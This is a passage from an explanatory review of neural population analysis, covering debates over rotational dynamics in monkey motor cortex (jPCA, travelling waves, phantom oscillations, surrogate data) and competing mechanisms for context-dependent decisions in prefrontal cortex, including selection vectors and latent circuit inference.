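Because xᵀMx is a single number, it equals its transpose, xᵀMᵀx, which is −xᵀMx. Only zero equals its own negative, so xᵀMx is zero, the state's distance from the origin never changes, and the state can only circle the origin. In two dimensions the rule becomes dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁, and the state moves around a circle at angular speed ω. In six dimensions the eigenvalues of M come in pairs, ±iω, and each pair defines a plane of rotation. jPCA plots the plane with the largest ω.

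The method finds a plane of strongest rotation in almost any data, so the plot alone is weak evidence. A better measure is how much worse the fit becomes when M is restricted to rotations. In the monkey data, the skew-symmetric M predicted changes in the state nearly as well as the best unrestricted M.

The strongest plane captured 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together. The state usually rotated in two or three planes, at a different speed in each, and together these planes captured 50% to 70% of the variance. In each dataset the state rotated in the same direction for all reaches, even when the hand curved in opposite directions. Where a rotation started depended on the preparatory activity. For the two monkeys in which Churchland and colleagues compared fast and slow reaches, the fitted rotation speeds were between 8.8 and 13.5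 radians per second, so the state would turn through only about 100° to 155° in 200 ms. Over a longer period, the state made 1 to 1.5 turns.

### The claim that motor cortex is an engine of movement

Churchland and colleagues concluded that one can probably understand motor cortex "as an engine of movement that uses lawful dynamics". On their account, preparation sets the starting state, and the dynamics then carry it along a path that produces the pattern of muscle activity. They see the neurons' apparent tuning to movement parameters as incidental.

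Part of their evidence was that jPCA found no consistent rotation in three other datasets. Two were simulated populations of neurons, one tuned to hand velocity and the other responding to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The researchers matched both to the real recordings in neuron count and noise. The third dataset was the recorded activity of the monkeys' arm muscles.

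They also built a model in which two rotations add up to the activity of a shoulder muscle. The frequencies of the rotations were the same for every reach (2.8 Hz and 0.3 Hz in one dataset), but for each reach they adjusted the size and phase of both rotations and a constant. The correlation between the model and the muscle recordings was 0.97 to 0.99, which is less impressive than it sounds because each reach had five adjustable values to match one short, smooth curve.

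The comparison of fast and slow reaches was more telling. If neurons represented velocity, their activity should unfold faster during fast reaches, whereas the model predicts larger rotations at the same frequency. The monkeys' rotations were larger for fast reaches and, if anything, slightly slower. The frequencies were 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and 12.2 and 13.5 in the other.

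Although Churchland and colleagues used the image of an engine, they wrote that the circuitry behind the rotations was unclear, and that it might lie within motor cortex or form a loop with the spinal cord and deeper brain structures. The entries of the table M connect components, so that one component appears to excite a second, which inhibits the first, but the researchers did not know whether neurons are wired in the same way.

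### Neurons that fire in sequence

A rotation can also arise among neurons that do not influence one another at all. Suppose neuron i follows a cosine wave with its own delay φᵢ. Its activity is

cos(ωt − φᵢ) = cos φᵢ cos ωt + sin φᵢ sin ωt.

The population state is therefore a mixture of two fixed patterns, weighted by cos ωt and sin ωt, and these weights trace a circle over time. *Closed-loop two-photon functional imaging in a freely moving animal* uses the same fact to analyse waves of activity in crawling larvae, where the first two principal components should be waves a quarter of a cycle apart. The delays could come from connections between the neurons, but a common input that reaches each neuron at a different time would produce the same circle.

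In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) looked for such delays in one of Churchland's datasets, which contains 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. When they sorted the neurons by time of peak firing, the activity formed a wave across the population. The order persisted from one reach to the next, with some jitter.

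They then simulated 218 neurons with no relation to movement. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity slightly later than the neuron before it, with a random height in each condition. At first jPCA returned noise. When they started the whole sequence later in half of the conditions, it returned circles. It also returned circles if they left the timing unchanged but skipped the step that subtracts each neuron's average over conditions. When all the neurons peaked at the same time, jPCA returned no circles under any of these settings.

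The subtraction explains the first failure. If the sequence has the same timing in every condition, the average contains the whole sequence, and subtracting the average leaves only the random differences in height. If the timing varies, a single average cannot match every condition, so part of the sequence remains. With the standard settings, a repeated order of peaks can therefore produce the rotations only if it starts earlier in some conditions than in others.

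Lebedev and colleagues also used ordinary regression to turn the monkey data into a figure of eight, and the fit also held for reaches left out of the fitting. They argue that nobody would take the figure of eight for a mechanism. The comparison is a little unfair, because the regression was fitted to a chosen curve, whereas jPCA has to find one rule for how activity changes that holds for all reaches within six components. Their stronger argument is about causes: delays between neurons can come from direct connections, shared input or successive stages of processing, and jPCA would find rotations even in neurons pooled from different monkeys.

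Saurabh Vyas and colleagues replied in a 2020 review. According to *Rotational dynamics versus sequence-like responses*, a rejoinder from Lebedev's side, they argued that the rotations from simulated sequences differ from the real ones because real neurons change the timing and shape of their responses a great deal from one movement to another. The rejoinder reports that many of the recorded neurons keep the same shape and timing across movements. Others vary, but the variation occurs in a temporal order, and both kinds of neuron contribute to the rotations. It concludes that the sequences do not in principle contradict the dynamical view.

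In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Lebedev, Kuzmina and Kriukov (2024) measured the strength of rotation in several datasets with a complex number they call the gyration number. They found that a travelling wave consistently accounted for the rotations, and concluded that rotations and travelling waves are typically the same phenomenon.

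If the rotation reflects a travelling wave of activity, internal dynamics could still produce it, as Churchland proposed, because a network can generate such a wave through its own connections. But the rotation is then no better evidence for internal dynamics than the wave is, and waves have many possible causes.

### Phantom oscillations

Smoothness in the data can make PCA find waves even when no neuron oscillates. Maxwell Shinn described this effect in 2023 and called the waves phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording compare them to hallucinations and note that PCA has long been known to break images into waves for the same reason.

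Suppose every unit records the same smooth signal z with a different delay, so that xᵢ(t) = z(t − τᵢ). The signal can be a single bump. PCA usually starts from a table that compares units, but it can equally start from one that compares moments. Both tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors of the second are the time courses of the components. If the delays are evenly spread, the covariance between moments t and t′ depends only on the gap between them, so one can write it as k(t − t′). Multiplying this table by a cosine wave gives

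Σₜ′ k(t − t′) cos ωt′ = [Σₛ k(s) cos ωs] cos ωt,

where s is the gap. The terms that contain sines cancel, because k is the same for a gap forwards and a gap backwards. The wave comes out unchanged except for a constant factor, which makes it an eigenvector. The result is exact if time wraps around like a clock face and approximate for a long recording. In smooth data the factor is larger for slow waves, so these become the leading components.

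Even tiny delays have an effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) considers neurons that share a bell-shaped signal but come from different recording sessions, so their timing differs slightly. For a small shift,

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t),

where aᵢ is the neuron's weight and z′ is the slope of the signal. A second component therefore appears that resembles the slope. The slope is positive while the bell rises and negative while it falls, so plotting the signal against its slope draws a loop. Seven of Churchland's nine datasets did pool neurons recorded at different times. That cannot be the whole explanation of the rotations, however, since they also appeared in the two datasets from implanted arrays of electrodes, which record many neurons at once.

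### A random walk that looks two-dimensional

An extreme case of phantom oscillations is a point that wanders at random through a space with thousands of dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA makes of it. At each step the point moves by a random amount:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

Let X be the table of n positions, R the table of steps, and S the operation that subtracts each position from the next, so that SX = R. When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the random steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another. With the steps scaled to length one, RRᵀ is then close to the identity matrix, and the table that compares moments is

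XXᵀ = (SᵀS)⁻¹.

Apart from the ends, each row of SᵀS contains the numbers −1, 2, −1 around the diagonal. Applying such a row to a cosine wave gives

−cos ω(t − 1) + 2 cos ωt − cos ω(t + 1) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos ωt.

The cosine is again an eigenvector. After centring, the waves that fit the length of the walk have ω = πk/n, where k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Inverting the table inverts its eigenvalues, so for a long walk the variance of component k is

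λₖ = 1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²).

The variances are proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, component k holds a share of

6/(π²k²).

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The participation ratio is only 2.5, even though the walk has no preferred direction and moves through thousands of dimensions. At step t of n, the scores on the first two components follow cos(πt/n) and cos(2πt/n), so plotting one against the other gives a smooth arch. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the plots matched these curves very closely.

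They studied random walks because AI researchers use PCA to plot how a network's parameters change during training. For two image classifiers, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Two components can therefore explain 76% of the variance and trace a tidy curve, yet may reveal little about what a network is learning or what a brain is doing.

The monkeys' rotations are not just a random walk, though. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, and the slower ones hold more variance. jPCA looks for two patterns with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. In the monkey data, the same pattern also has to lead in every reach. Smoothness explains why waves appear, but it does not explain why the state always turns the same way.

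### Surrogate data

Researchers can test how much smoothness and correlation can explain by creating surrogate data that share these statistics with the recording but are otherwise random. If the surrogates rotate as much as the recording does, these statistics are enough to explain the rotation.

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, first weakened one of Churchland's arguments by showing that simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, with varying delays, were enough to produce rotations. They then reassigned each neuron's responses separately among the kinds of reach, while keeping the overall relationships between neurons. Rotations in the motor cortex data depended on the original assignment, but those in the simulated data did not. Lebedev and colleagues object that such reshuffling can make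 jPCA fail for technical reasons. In their own reanalysis, shuffling the conditions left obvious curves in the principal components, yet jPCA returned noise until they shifted the timing of half the conditions.

Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham published a more general test in 2017. They described a recording by three covariance matrices, which measure how similar its activity is across times, neurons and conditions. They generated surrogate data that matched all three matrices but were otherwise as random as possible. The motor cortex data fitted rotational dynamics better than these surrogates did. Cunningham had helped to design jPCA, so he was not a sceptic, but the comparison is demanding, and it shows that smoothness and correlations are not enough to explain the rotations.

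The test does not exclude Lebedev's explanation. If neuron A always peaks before neuron B, the covariance tables do not preserve that order, because they are symmetric. A will lead in some surrogates and B in others, so the state will not turn in a consistent direction. Recordings with a fixed firing order would therefore also score higher than the surrogates, whether the order came from the cortex's own connections or from a delayed common input.

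### Movements and brain areas that break the pattern

If jPCA found rotations in any smooth recording from motor cortex, it should find them for every kind of movement. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, tested this with monkeys that kept their arms still while a robot presented objects for them to grasp. They analysed only the activity before the hand touched the object. The responses of single neurons were as varied as during reaching, but the rotations were weak or absent.

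Suresh and colleagues then dropped the restriction to rotations and used the first ten principal components to predict those components' rates of change. The predictions were much worse for grasping than for reaching. They also tried LFADS, a neural network that reduces noise in single trials by modelling the recording as the output of a dynamical system, possibly a nonlinear one. LFADS raised the R² of a joint-angle decoder from 0.57 to 0.93 for reaching but hardly improved it for grasping.

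A third measure, tangling, is high when nearly identical states change in different directions. This should not happen in a smooth system that runs without outside input, because its present state determines the next one. During reaching, motor cortex was much less tangled than the movement of the arm. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the movement of the hand, and about as tangled as somatosensory cortex, which mainly responds to signals from the body.

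These results show that the rotations during reaching are not an inevitable product of the method. They are also evidence against the idea that motor cortex generates all movements in the same way. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that grasping may have dynamics in more dimensions than they could resolve, or that inputs from other brain areas may disturb the cortex's own dynamics more during grasping than during reaching.

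Inputs to motor cortex could matter during reaching too. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes networks trained to control a simulated arm while receiving sensory feedback from it. The networks' activity rotated even without recurrent connections, so the feedback loop through the arm was enough to produce rotations. When the researchers pushed on monkeys' arms with sudden loads, activity rotated in somatosensory cortex as well as in motor cortex. Churchland and colleagues had pointed out that feedback cannot explain roughly the first 150 ms of the rotation during a reach, because the hand has not yet moved. This is a good argument against touch and position sense as the source of that early rotation, but it does not exclude input from elsewhere in the brain.

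Such input is hard to separate from an area's own dynamics when only that area is recorded. In *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023) tried to separate them using the small differences between repetitions of the same trial. If an area's own connections rotate its state, a chance deviation from the average path should rotate too. If input produces the rotation, the deviation may simply die away. In monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the average activity rotated strongly during eye movements, but the deviations suggested that inputs were responsible. A more direct test is to interrupt the input. Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues reported in 2020 that silencing the thalamus of mice at any stage of a reach disrupted motor cortex activity and the limb's movement, so motor cortex in mice does not simply run through a stored pattern once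 the movement has begun.

### Asking monkeys to run the activity backwards

Experimenters can use a brain-computer interface to test whether a monkey can change the time course of its neural activity, whatever produces that time course. The interface converts the activity of recorded neurons into the movement of a cursor on a screen, so the monkey has to change its population state to move the cursor, and it sees the result at once.

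Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, first observed the natural time courses of activity in motor cortex while monkeys used such an interface. They then challenged the monkeys to produce different time courses, including the natural ones in reverse, but the monkeys could not.

This experiment avoids several of the objections to jPCA. The result does not depend on how a plot looks. Smoothness cannot explain it, because a path run backwards is just as smooth and has the same principal components and variances, so something else must make one direction easier than the other. Pooling neurons from different animals would not explain it either, because the interface responds to neurons recorded together.

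According to the University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026), researchers have confirmed in humans the earlier finding that monkeys learn new cursor mappings more easily within the existing low-dimensional space. Oby and colleagues add that the order of states is constrained as well as the set. The limit may not be permanent, and weeks of training might produce a different result. Carnegie Mellon University describes the sequences as obligatory over one to two hours, and Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, describes the conclusion as an inability to change rapidly.

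Oby and colleagues take their result to support the view that the time courses reflect the computational mechanisms of the underlying network. The result is good evidence that the network constrains the activity, but many different networks would prevent a monkey from reversing the sequence. A ring of recurrent connections could rotate the state in only one direction. A chain in which each group of neurons excites the next could do the same, since activity cannot travel back along one-way connections. The constraint could even come from outside motor cortex, from an area that sends it a fixed sequence of inputs.

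To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to push the state ahead directly, as researchers did with the bump in the fruit fly's compass. If motor cortex generates the rotation itself, the state should continue from the new point, and the muscles should receive the rest of the pattern early. In monkeys, the experimenter would also have to control the inputs to motor cortex, because the effects of the push can spread to other areas and return as input.

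### Sparse component analysis

The dispute over rotations concerns one pattern during part of the movement, but a reach involves several operations, such as preparing, moving and holding the arm at the target. PCA tends to mix the activity for these operations in the same components. Suppose one population pattern has strength p(t) during preparation, and an orthogonal pattern has strength m(t) during movement. If the two strengths have equal variance and are never above zero at the same time, their covariance is negative. The principal components are then (p − m)/√2 and (p + m)/√2, and both are active during both periods.

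Sparse component analysis is a method for pulling such patterns apart. Musacchio (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, explains the reasoning of its developers, Zimnik and colleagues. If a brain area uses different computations flexibly, it will often use them at different times, so there should be a set of components each of which is active during only part of the task. In simplified form, the method looks for scores Z and weights V that minimise

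‖X − ZV‖² + λ Σ|zₖ(t)|,

and an additional penalty keeps the components close to right angles. The first term is the reconstruction error, as in PCA. The second adds up the sizes of all the scores, and λ sets how much this matters.

In the example, the separated and mixed components reconstruct the data equally well. But at a moment of preparation when p = 1 and m = 0, the separated scores add up to 1, while the mixed scores add up to 1/√2 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the separated components. Unlike demixed PCA, the method doesn't need labels for preparation and movement.

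*Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* applies it to a task that includes slow ramps, sine waves of different frequencies and a "chirp", a wave whose frequency changes over time. During a slow sine wave, the activity reused the dimensions associated with slow upward and downward ramps, one after the other. During the chirp, it reused those associated with sine waves at 1, 2 and 3 Hz. This reuse is hard to reconcile with a single rotation that always stays in the same plane, and it suggests that the cortex uses different dynamics for different parts of a movement.

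The method finds separate components partly because it favors them. It would have no basis for separating two computations that always run at the same time, and it could split one long sequence of peaks, like the one in Lebedev's simulation, into several components that look like separate steps. Timing can suggest that two components belong to different computations, but to confirm this, an experimenter would have to disrupt one and check whether the other still performed its function.

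## Choosing by colour or by motion: one prefrontal dataset, several mechanisms

It is hard to specify in advance what motor cortex has to compute during a reach. The computation is easier to specify in some decision tasks, where the brain has to base a choice on one signal while ignoring another, and swap the two when the instructions change. Several groups have analysed the same recordings from monkeys doing such a task and reached different conclusions about how the prefrontal cortex selects the relevant signal.

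Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed two macaques a display of moving, coloured dots for 750 ms at a time. The dots tended to move left or right and to be red or green, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The shape and colour of the mark it had been staring at told it whether to judge motion or colour, so the same dots could call for opposite answers. Mante and colleagues varied the strength of the motion and colour signals independently. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant signal and only weakly on the other.

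### The irrelevant signal was still there

Many earlier studies of attention suggested that the brain weakens irrelevant signals in its sensory areas, before they reach prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues tested this by recording in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 "multi-units", signals that combine the activity of several neurons. Most of these were recorded in separate sessions, so each population state combines averages from many days.

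Single neurons were hard to interpret because a typical one responded to the choice, the cue and both features of the dots at once. Mante and colleagues therefore reduced the dimensionality of the data in two steps. They first ran PCA and kept 12 components to remove noise, then used regression to estimate how much each unit's activity depended on the choice, the motion, the colour and the context. The estimates for motion, one per unit, together define a direction in the space of population states, as do those for each of the other three variables. The researchers adjusted the four directions to lie at right angles and projected the activity onto them. Like demixed PCA, this method uses the experimenter's labels to decide which directions to look for.

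When a monkey was judging colour, the motion of the dots still pushed the population state along the motion axis, and Mante and colleagues found no sign that the brain had filtered it out beforehand. They could not separate colour from choice in monkey F, so the evidence about colour comes mostly from the other monkey, A. Aoi, Mante and Pillow used a different method and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in prefrontal cortex (*Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, 2020).

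If the irrelevant signal reaches prefrontal cortex but does not affect the choice, something there might be discarding it. To find out how that could work, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same task. The network's activity resembled the monkeys' neural activity, and the researchers could analyse how the network worked.

### How a selection vector works

The network represented its running decision as a position along an approximate line attractor, a row of states at which activity can rest. Evidence for one target moved the state one way along the row, and evidence for the other moved it back. The puzzle is how the same pulse of motion evidence can move the state when motion matters but not when colour matters.

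A system with three coordinates is enough to show one answer. Let c be the position along the line, which I will call the choice axis, and let p and q be two other directions in which activity fades away:

dc/dt = ap, dp/dt = −p, dq/dt = −q.

Suppose a pulse of motion evidence sets p to 1. Then p decays as e^(−t), and while it decays it pushes c, which ends up at a. A pulse that sets q to 1 simply fades. In general, a pulse that displaces the state by i = (c₀, p₀, q₀) finally moves the choice by

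c₀ + ap₀ = s · i, where s = (1, a, 0).

The list s, called the selection vector, gives how much each direction of input eventually counts towards the choice. A selection vector plays the same role near any line attractor with approximately linear dynamics, dr/dt = Mr. It satisfies sᵀM = 0, so s · r stays constant while the rest of the disturbance dies out.

The cue can set a to 1 in the motion context and to 0 in the colour context. Just after a motion pulse, the state is (0, 1, 0) in both contexts, so a plot would show the motion signal equally strongly in both. But the pulse moves the choice by 1 in the motion context and does not move it in the colour context, even though the choice axis has not turned. Mante and colleagues proposed this mechanism for the monkeys, in which the cue changes the network's dynamics so that the selection vector lines up with the relevant input and lies at right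 angles to the irrelevant one.

The proposal explained how an irrelevant signal could appear in prefrontal activity without affecting the choice. The evidence that monkeys use this mechanism was indirect, because Mante and colleagues had trained the network to do the task, not to match the neurons, and had compared its activity with the recordings only qualitatively.

### Three solutions behind one plot

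Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, a group that includes Mante and Sussillo, showed that the same plot fits other mechanisms. A pulse must have a larger effect when it is relevant, so s · i must be larger in that context. Write Δ for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar for the average of the two. Then

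Δ(s · i) = Δs · ī + s̄ · Δi.

The first term is selection vector modulation, in which the circuit's own dynamics change. The second is input modulation, in which the cue changes how the pulse displaces the circuit. Pagan and colleagues split the second term again, according to whether the change in the input lies along the choice axis (direct input modulation) or at right angles to it (indirect input modulation). The three-coordinate system can do all three:

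| Solution | Selection vector, relevant → irrelevant | Input pulse, relevant → irrelevant | When the pulse's effect on the choice differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | (1, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) in both | Gradually |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1, 0) in both | (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 1) | Gradually |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1, 0) in both | (1, 0, 1) → (0, 0, 1) | At once |

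In every row, a relevant pulse eventually moves the choice by 1 and an irrelevant pulse moves it by 0, though the irrelevant pulse is still present. With indirect input modulation, the irrelevant pulse moves from p to q, where it is just as large but has no effect on the choice. An axis halfway between p and q would show the pulse equally strongly in both contexts, so someone looking at that axis would wrongly conclude that the input had not changed.

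Any network that does the task can mix the three solutions, so Pagan and colleagues represent each network as a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure cases. Their algebra assumes that the dynamics near the line are roughly linear and that the choice axis points the same way in both contexts. In their recordings, the axes for the two contexts differed by only 1.6° on average. Another group has reported that the axis turns between contexts in monkey parietal cortex, which would add a fourth component.

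Pagan and colleagues then built recurrent networks at chosen points throughout the triangle. All of them did the task and produced plots that looked like the monkey data. But when the researchers trained 1,000 networks in the ordinary way, most ended up near the corner for selection vector modulation. A trained network can therefore show that a mechanism is possible, but it is weak evidence that the brain uses that mechanism, even if training usually produces it.

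### Pulses of sound in rats

The last column of the table suggests a test. If researchers knew exactly when each pulse of evidence arrived, they could measure whether the effects of relevant and irrelevant pulses on the choice axis diverge immediately or gradually.

Pagan and colleagues did this with rats and sounds. In each trial, the rat heard very short tones at random times for 1.3 seconds, about 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was high or low. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In others, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. They recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. When they repeated Mante's analysis, the irrelevant feature was again clearly visible.

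They estimated how a single tone moved the state along the choice axis over time, and subtracted the response when the tone was irrelevant from the response when it was relevant. In the three-coordinate system, this difference is 1 from the start with direct input modulation, but grows as 1 − e^(−t) with either of the other two solutions. The slope of the difference therefore indicates how much of the solution is direct, and it did so in the engineered networks.

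All the rats performed well, but the slope varied widely from rat to rat, and a rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for frequency.

The theory also predicts that if a rat relies on one of the gradual solutions, the gap between the weights it gives to relevant and irrelevant tones will shrink towards the end of the trial. With direct input modulation, the gap will stay constant. The gap shrinks in the gradual solutions because a tone just before the decision has little time to take effect. In the three-coordinate system, a relevant tone has 63% of its full effect if it arrives one decay time before the decision, and about 10% if it arrives a tenth of a decay time before.

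Pagan and colleagues measured the neural slopes from tones in the first half of the trial and the behavioural slopes from tones in the second half, so that random quirks of particular tones could not create a correlation between the two. The correlation was −0.73, negative as the theory predicts. There are only 14 points, two from each rat, but the prediction was specific, and it is hard to see why two such different measurements would agree if the framework were badly wrong.

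The test leaves half of the question open. Selection vector modulation and indirect input modulation both act gradually, and Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the dynamics or the inputs change. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also look like direct input modulation.

The mechanism may also differ between tasks and brain areas. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* reports recordings from auditory and medial prefrontal cortex in which the prefrontal neurons encoded the relevant stimulus but not the irrelevant one. The older theory, that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal early, would predict this.

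### Two models with the same fit

The monkeys saw a continuous display, not separate pulses, so nobody can apply the rat test to the original data. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, tried to separate the mechanisms by fitting models closely to the recorded activity. Their models have the same basic form as the linear model of the worm by Creamer, Leifer and Pillow:

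xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ,

except that x is now a short list of latent variables, from which the model reconstructs the activity of every neuron. The inputs u carry the motion and colour signals. In one set of models, the cue could change only the dynamics, A. In another, it could change only how the inputs enter, B.

The two sets fitted the data equally well, including conditions left out of the fitting, and both reproduced Mante's plots. Models in which neither A nor B could change did much worse. In the models with changing inputs, the inputs did not have to change much. On average, the motion input was 38% weaker when it was irrelevant and the colour input 22% weaker, with a modest change in direction. Some studies of attention have found effects of this size in sensory areas.

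Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both sets of models to a trained network whose inputs were the same in both contexts by design. Both sets again fitted equally well, so the quality of a fit may not show which mechanism produced the activity. The models with changing inputs needed a very large number of latent variables and extreme amplification to fit the network, which might have raised suspicion, but neither set had these features when fitted to the monkey data.

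The two sets of models did respond differently to perturbations. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated brief pushes to the activity along each of the first 20 principal components of the monkey data. Several of these pushes grew before fading in the models with changing dynamics, but they only faded in the models with changing inputs. One of the clearest cases was the fifteenth component, which a two- or three-dimensional plot would have left out.

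### A latent circuit of eight nodes

All the analyses so far describe how activity moves, but they do not say which connections move it. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, put connections into the dimensionality reduction itself. They describe the activity y of all the units as a mixture of a few patterns,

y = Qx,

where each column of Q is a pattern across the units and x contains the strengths of the patterns. PCA does the same, but it places no condition on how the strengths change from one moment to the next. Langdon and Engel require them to behave like the nodes of a small circuit:

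dx/dt = −x + [wx + bu]₊.

Here w contains the connections between the nodes, b contains the connections from the task's inputs u, and the brackets set negative values to zero. The nodes must also produce the correct choice through output weights. The fitting procedure adjusts the patterns and all the connections together so that the model reproduces the recorded activity and the behaviour.

Langdon and Engel first tried this on a recurrent network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, trained on the colour and motion task. They used eight nodes, one for each context, each direction of motion, each colour and each choice. The fitted circuit captured 96% of the variance in test data. The network's first eight principal components captured 97.9%, so the circuit's figure is not remarkable by itself.

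The fitted connections were more informative. Each motion or colour node excited the matching choice node, for example red to right, and each context node inhibited the nodes for the other feature. So in the motion context, the circuit suppresses the red and green nodes, and colour cannot drive the choice. Theorists had designed circuits like this by hand long before, and Mante's results had seemed to count against them.

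Since this network's connections are known, Langdon and Engel could check whether the circuit was really in it. Let W be the table of 2,500 connection weights among the 50 units. If pattern qⱼ is active, Wqⱼ gives the input that each unit receives as a result. The overlap of that input with pattern qᵢ is

qᵢᵀWqⱼ,

which should equal the connection from node j to node i in the small circuit. The two sets of connections had a correlation of 0.89. The fitting procedure had used the network's activity and the task's inputs and outputs, but none of its weights, so this agreement is good evidence that the circuit exists in the network.

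The same formula gives a way to alter one connection of the small circuit inside the large network. Adding ε qᵢqⱼᵀ to W changes the connection from node j to node i by ε and leaves the other 63 unchanged, because the patterns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Langdon and Engel used this to weaken the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. Colour then began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, as expected from the small circuit. When they weakened the connection from red to the right-hand choice, the network made that choice less often on colour trials.

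Langdon and Engel repeated the fitting on 200 trained networks, starting from 100 random settings for each and keeping the ten best fits. The ten circuits for each network were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98. Across networks, the circuits fell into three clusters, which differed mainly in how evenly they treated the two sides, and all three used suppression. The task alone did not force this result, since circuits fitted after shuffling a network's responses among the trial conditions still did the task but had more varied connections. This test is similar to the one that used surrogate data for motor cortex.

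### Decodable signals and used signals

Other methods find the irrelevant signal at full strength, which is surprising if the network suppresses it. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder, a weighted sum of the units' activity, to report the motion on every trial. Motion was as strong on colour trials as on motion trials along the decoder's axis, but in the same 50 units it was suppressed on colour trials along the motion axis from the latent circuit.

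They then stimulated the network along each axis by the same amount. Stimulation along the circuit's axis shifted the network's choices on motion trials, as if the input had contained more rightward motion, while stimulation along the decoder's axis had little effect.

The decoder's training probably explains this. Suppose the network carries motion in two patterns, one that drives the choice but is suppressed on colour trials, and another that is present on every trial but drives nothing. A decoder trained to read out motion on every trial will rely on the second pattern, because the first is often missing. It will decode motion accurately from a real signal that the network doesn't use, just as the component with 99% of the variance had no effect on the output of the two-unit circuit. Regression of the kind that Mante and colleagues used has a similar weakness, since it finds directions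 that correlate with the stimulus, whether or not they affect the choice.

Timing may add to the confusion. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained a network on a similar task and measured how sensitive its whole state was to each input. The network was at first about equally sensitive to the relevant and irrelevant inputs, but by the time of the decision its sensitivity to the irrelevant one had dropped sharply. In a network like this, the irrelevant signal would look present early in the trial and suppressed later.

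### The latent circuit in monkeys

Langdon and Engel next fitted the eight-node model to Mante's recordings, using 727 units from monkey A and 574 from monkey F. This time the irrelevant signals were clearly suppressed in both animals. The fitted circuit again had inhibitory connections from each context node to the nodes for the irrelevant feature.

They then fitted the same model with the connections between its nodes set to zero. This gave different axes, along which the irrelevant signals showed little suppression. The result matches Mante's and comes from the same data and fitting procedure, so the disagreement seems to come from whether the method includes interactions. The comparison does not show which of the two axes the monkey's brain uses, because both signals are in the recordings, as they were in the 50-unit network.

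Langdon and Engel settled that in the network by stimulating it. They could not do this in the monkeys, where the evidence comes from the model's fit and the monkeys' mistakes. Within the eight dimensions it selected, the model accounted for 88% of the variance in monkey A and 76% in monkey F, but those dimensions held only 11% and 7% of the total variance. Some other mechanism could be at work in the rest of the activity. The low share does not refute the model by itself, and other studies have found similarly small shares of task-related activity in prefrontal cortex. The version without connections captured even less, 0.6% and 1.1%, though it also had fewer adjustable parameters.

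To study the mistakes, Langdon and Engel looked at trials on which motion and colour pointed to different targets. If errors happen because suppression fails, the irrelevant signal should be stronger on error trials than on correct ones, and it was, in both contexts and both monkeys. This is the best evidence that the suppression affects the monkeys' choices. But on these errors the monkey chooses the target that the irrelevant signal favours, so any choice-related activity that leaked onto the motion or colour axis would also make that signal look stronger. Langdon and Engel checked that a correlation with choice could not explain the suppression itself. I would still put less weight on the colour result from monkey F, because Mante and colleagues could not separate colour from choice in that animal.

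The latent circuit model is also a form of dimensionality reduction, and it too can find only structure that its equations allow. But unlike the other methods, it proposes connections, so it predicts what will happen when someone changes them. Those predictions held in the artificial network. For the monkeys, the model offers a specific and plausible hypothesis that nobody has yet tested by intervention.

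### Does inhibition settle the choice between the solutions?

The latent circuit suggests that the monkeys suppress the irrelevant signal. Pagan and colleagues classify an idealised version of this circuit as purely indirect input modulation, one of their three solutions. But Langdon and Engel report that their networks also show the selection vector mechanism described by Mante and colleagues, and they regard that mechanism as a local, linear description of the inhibition.

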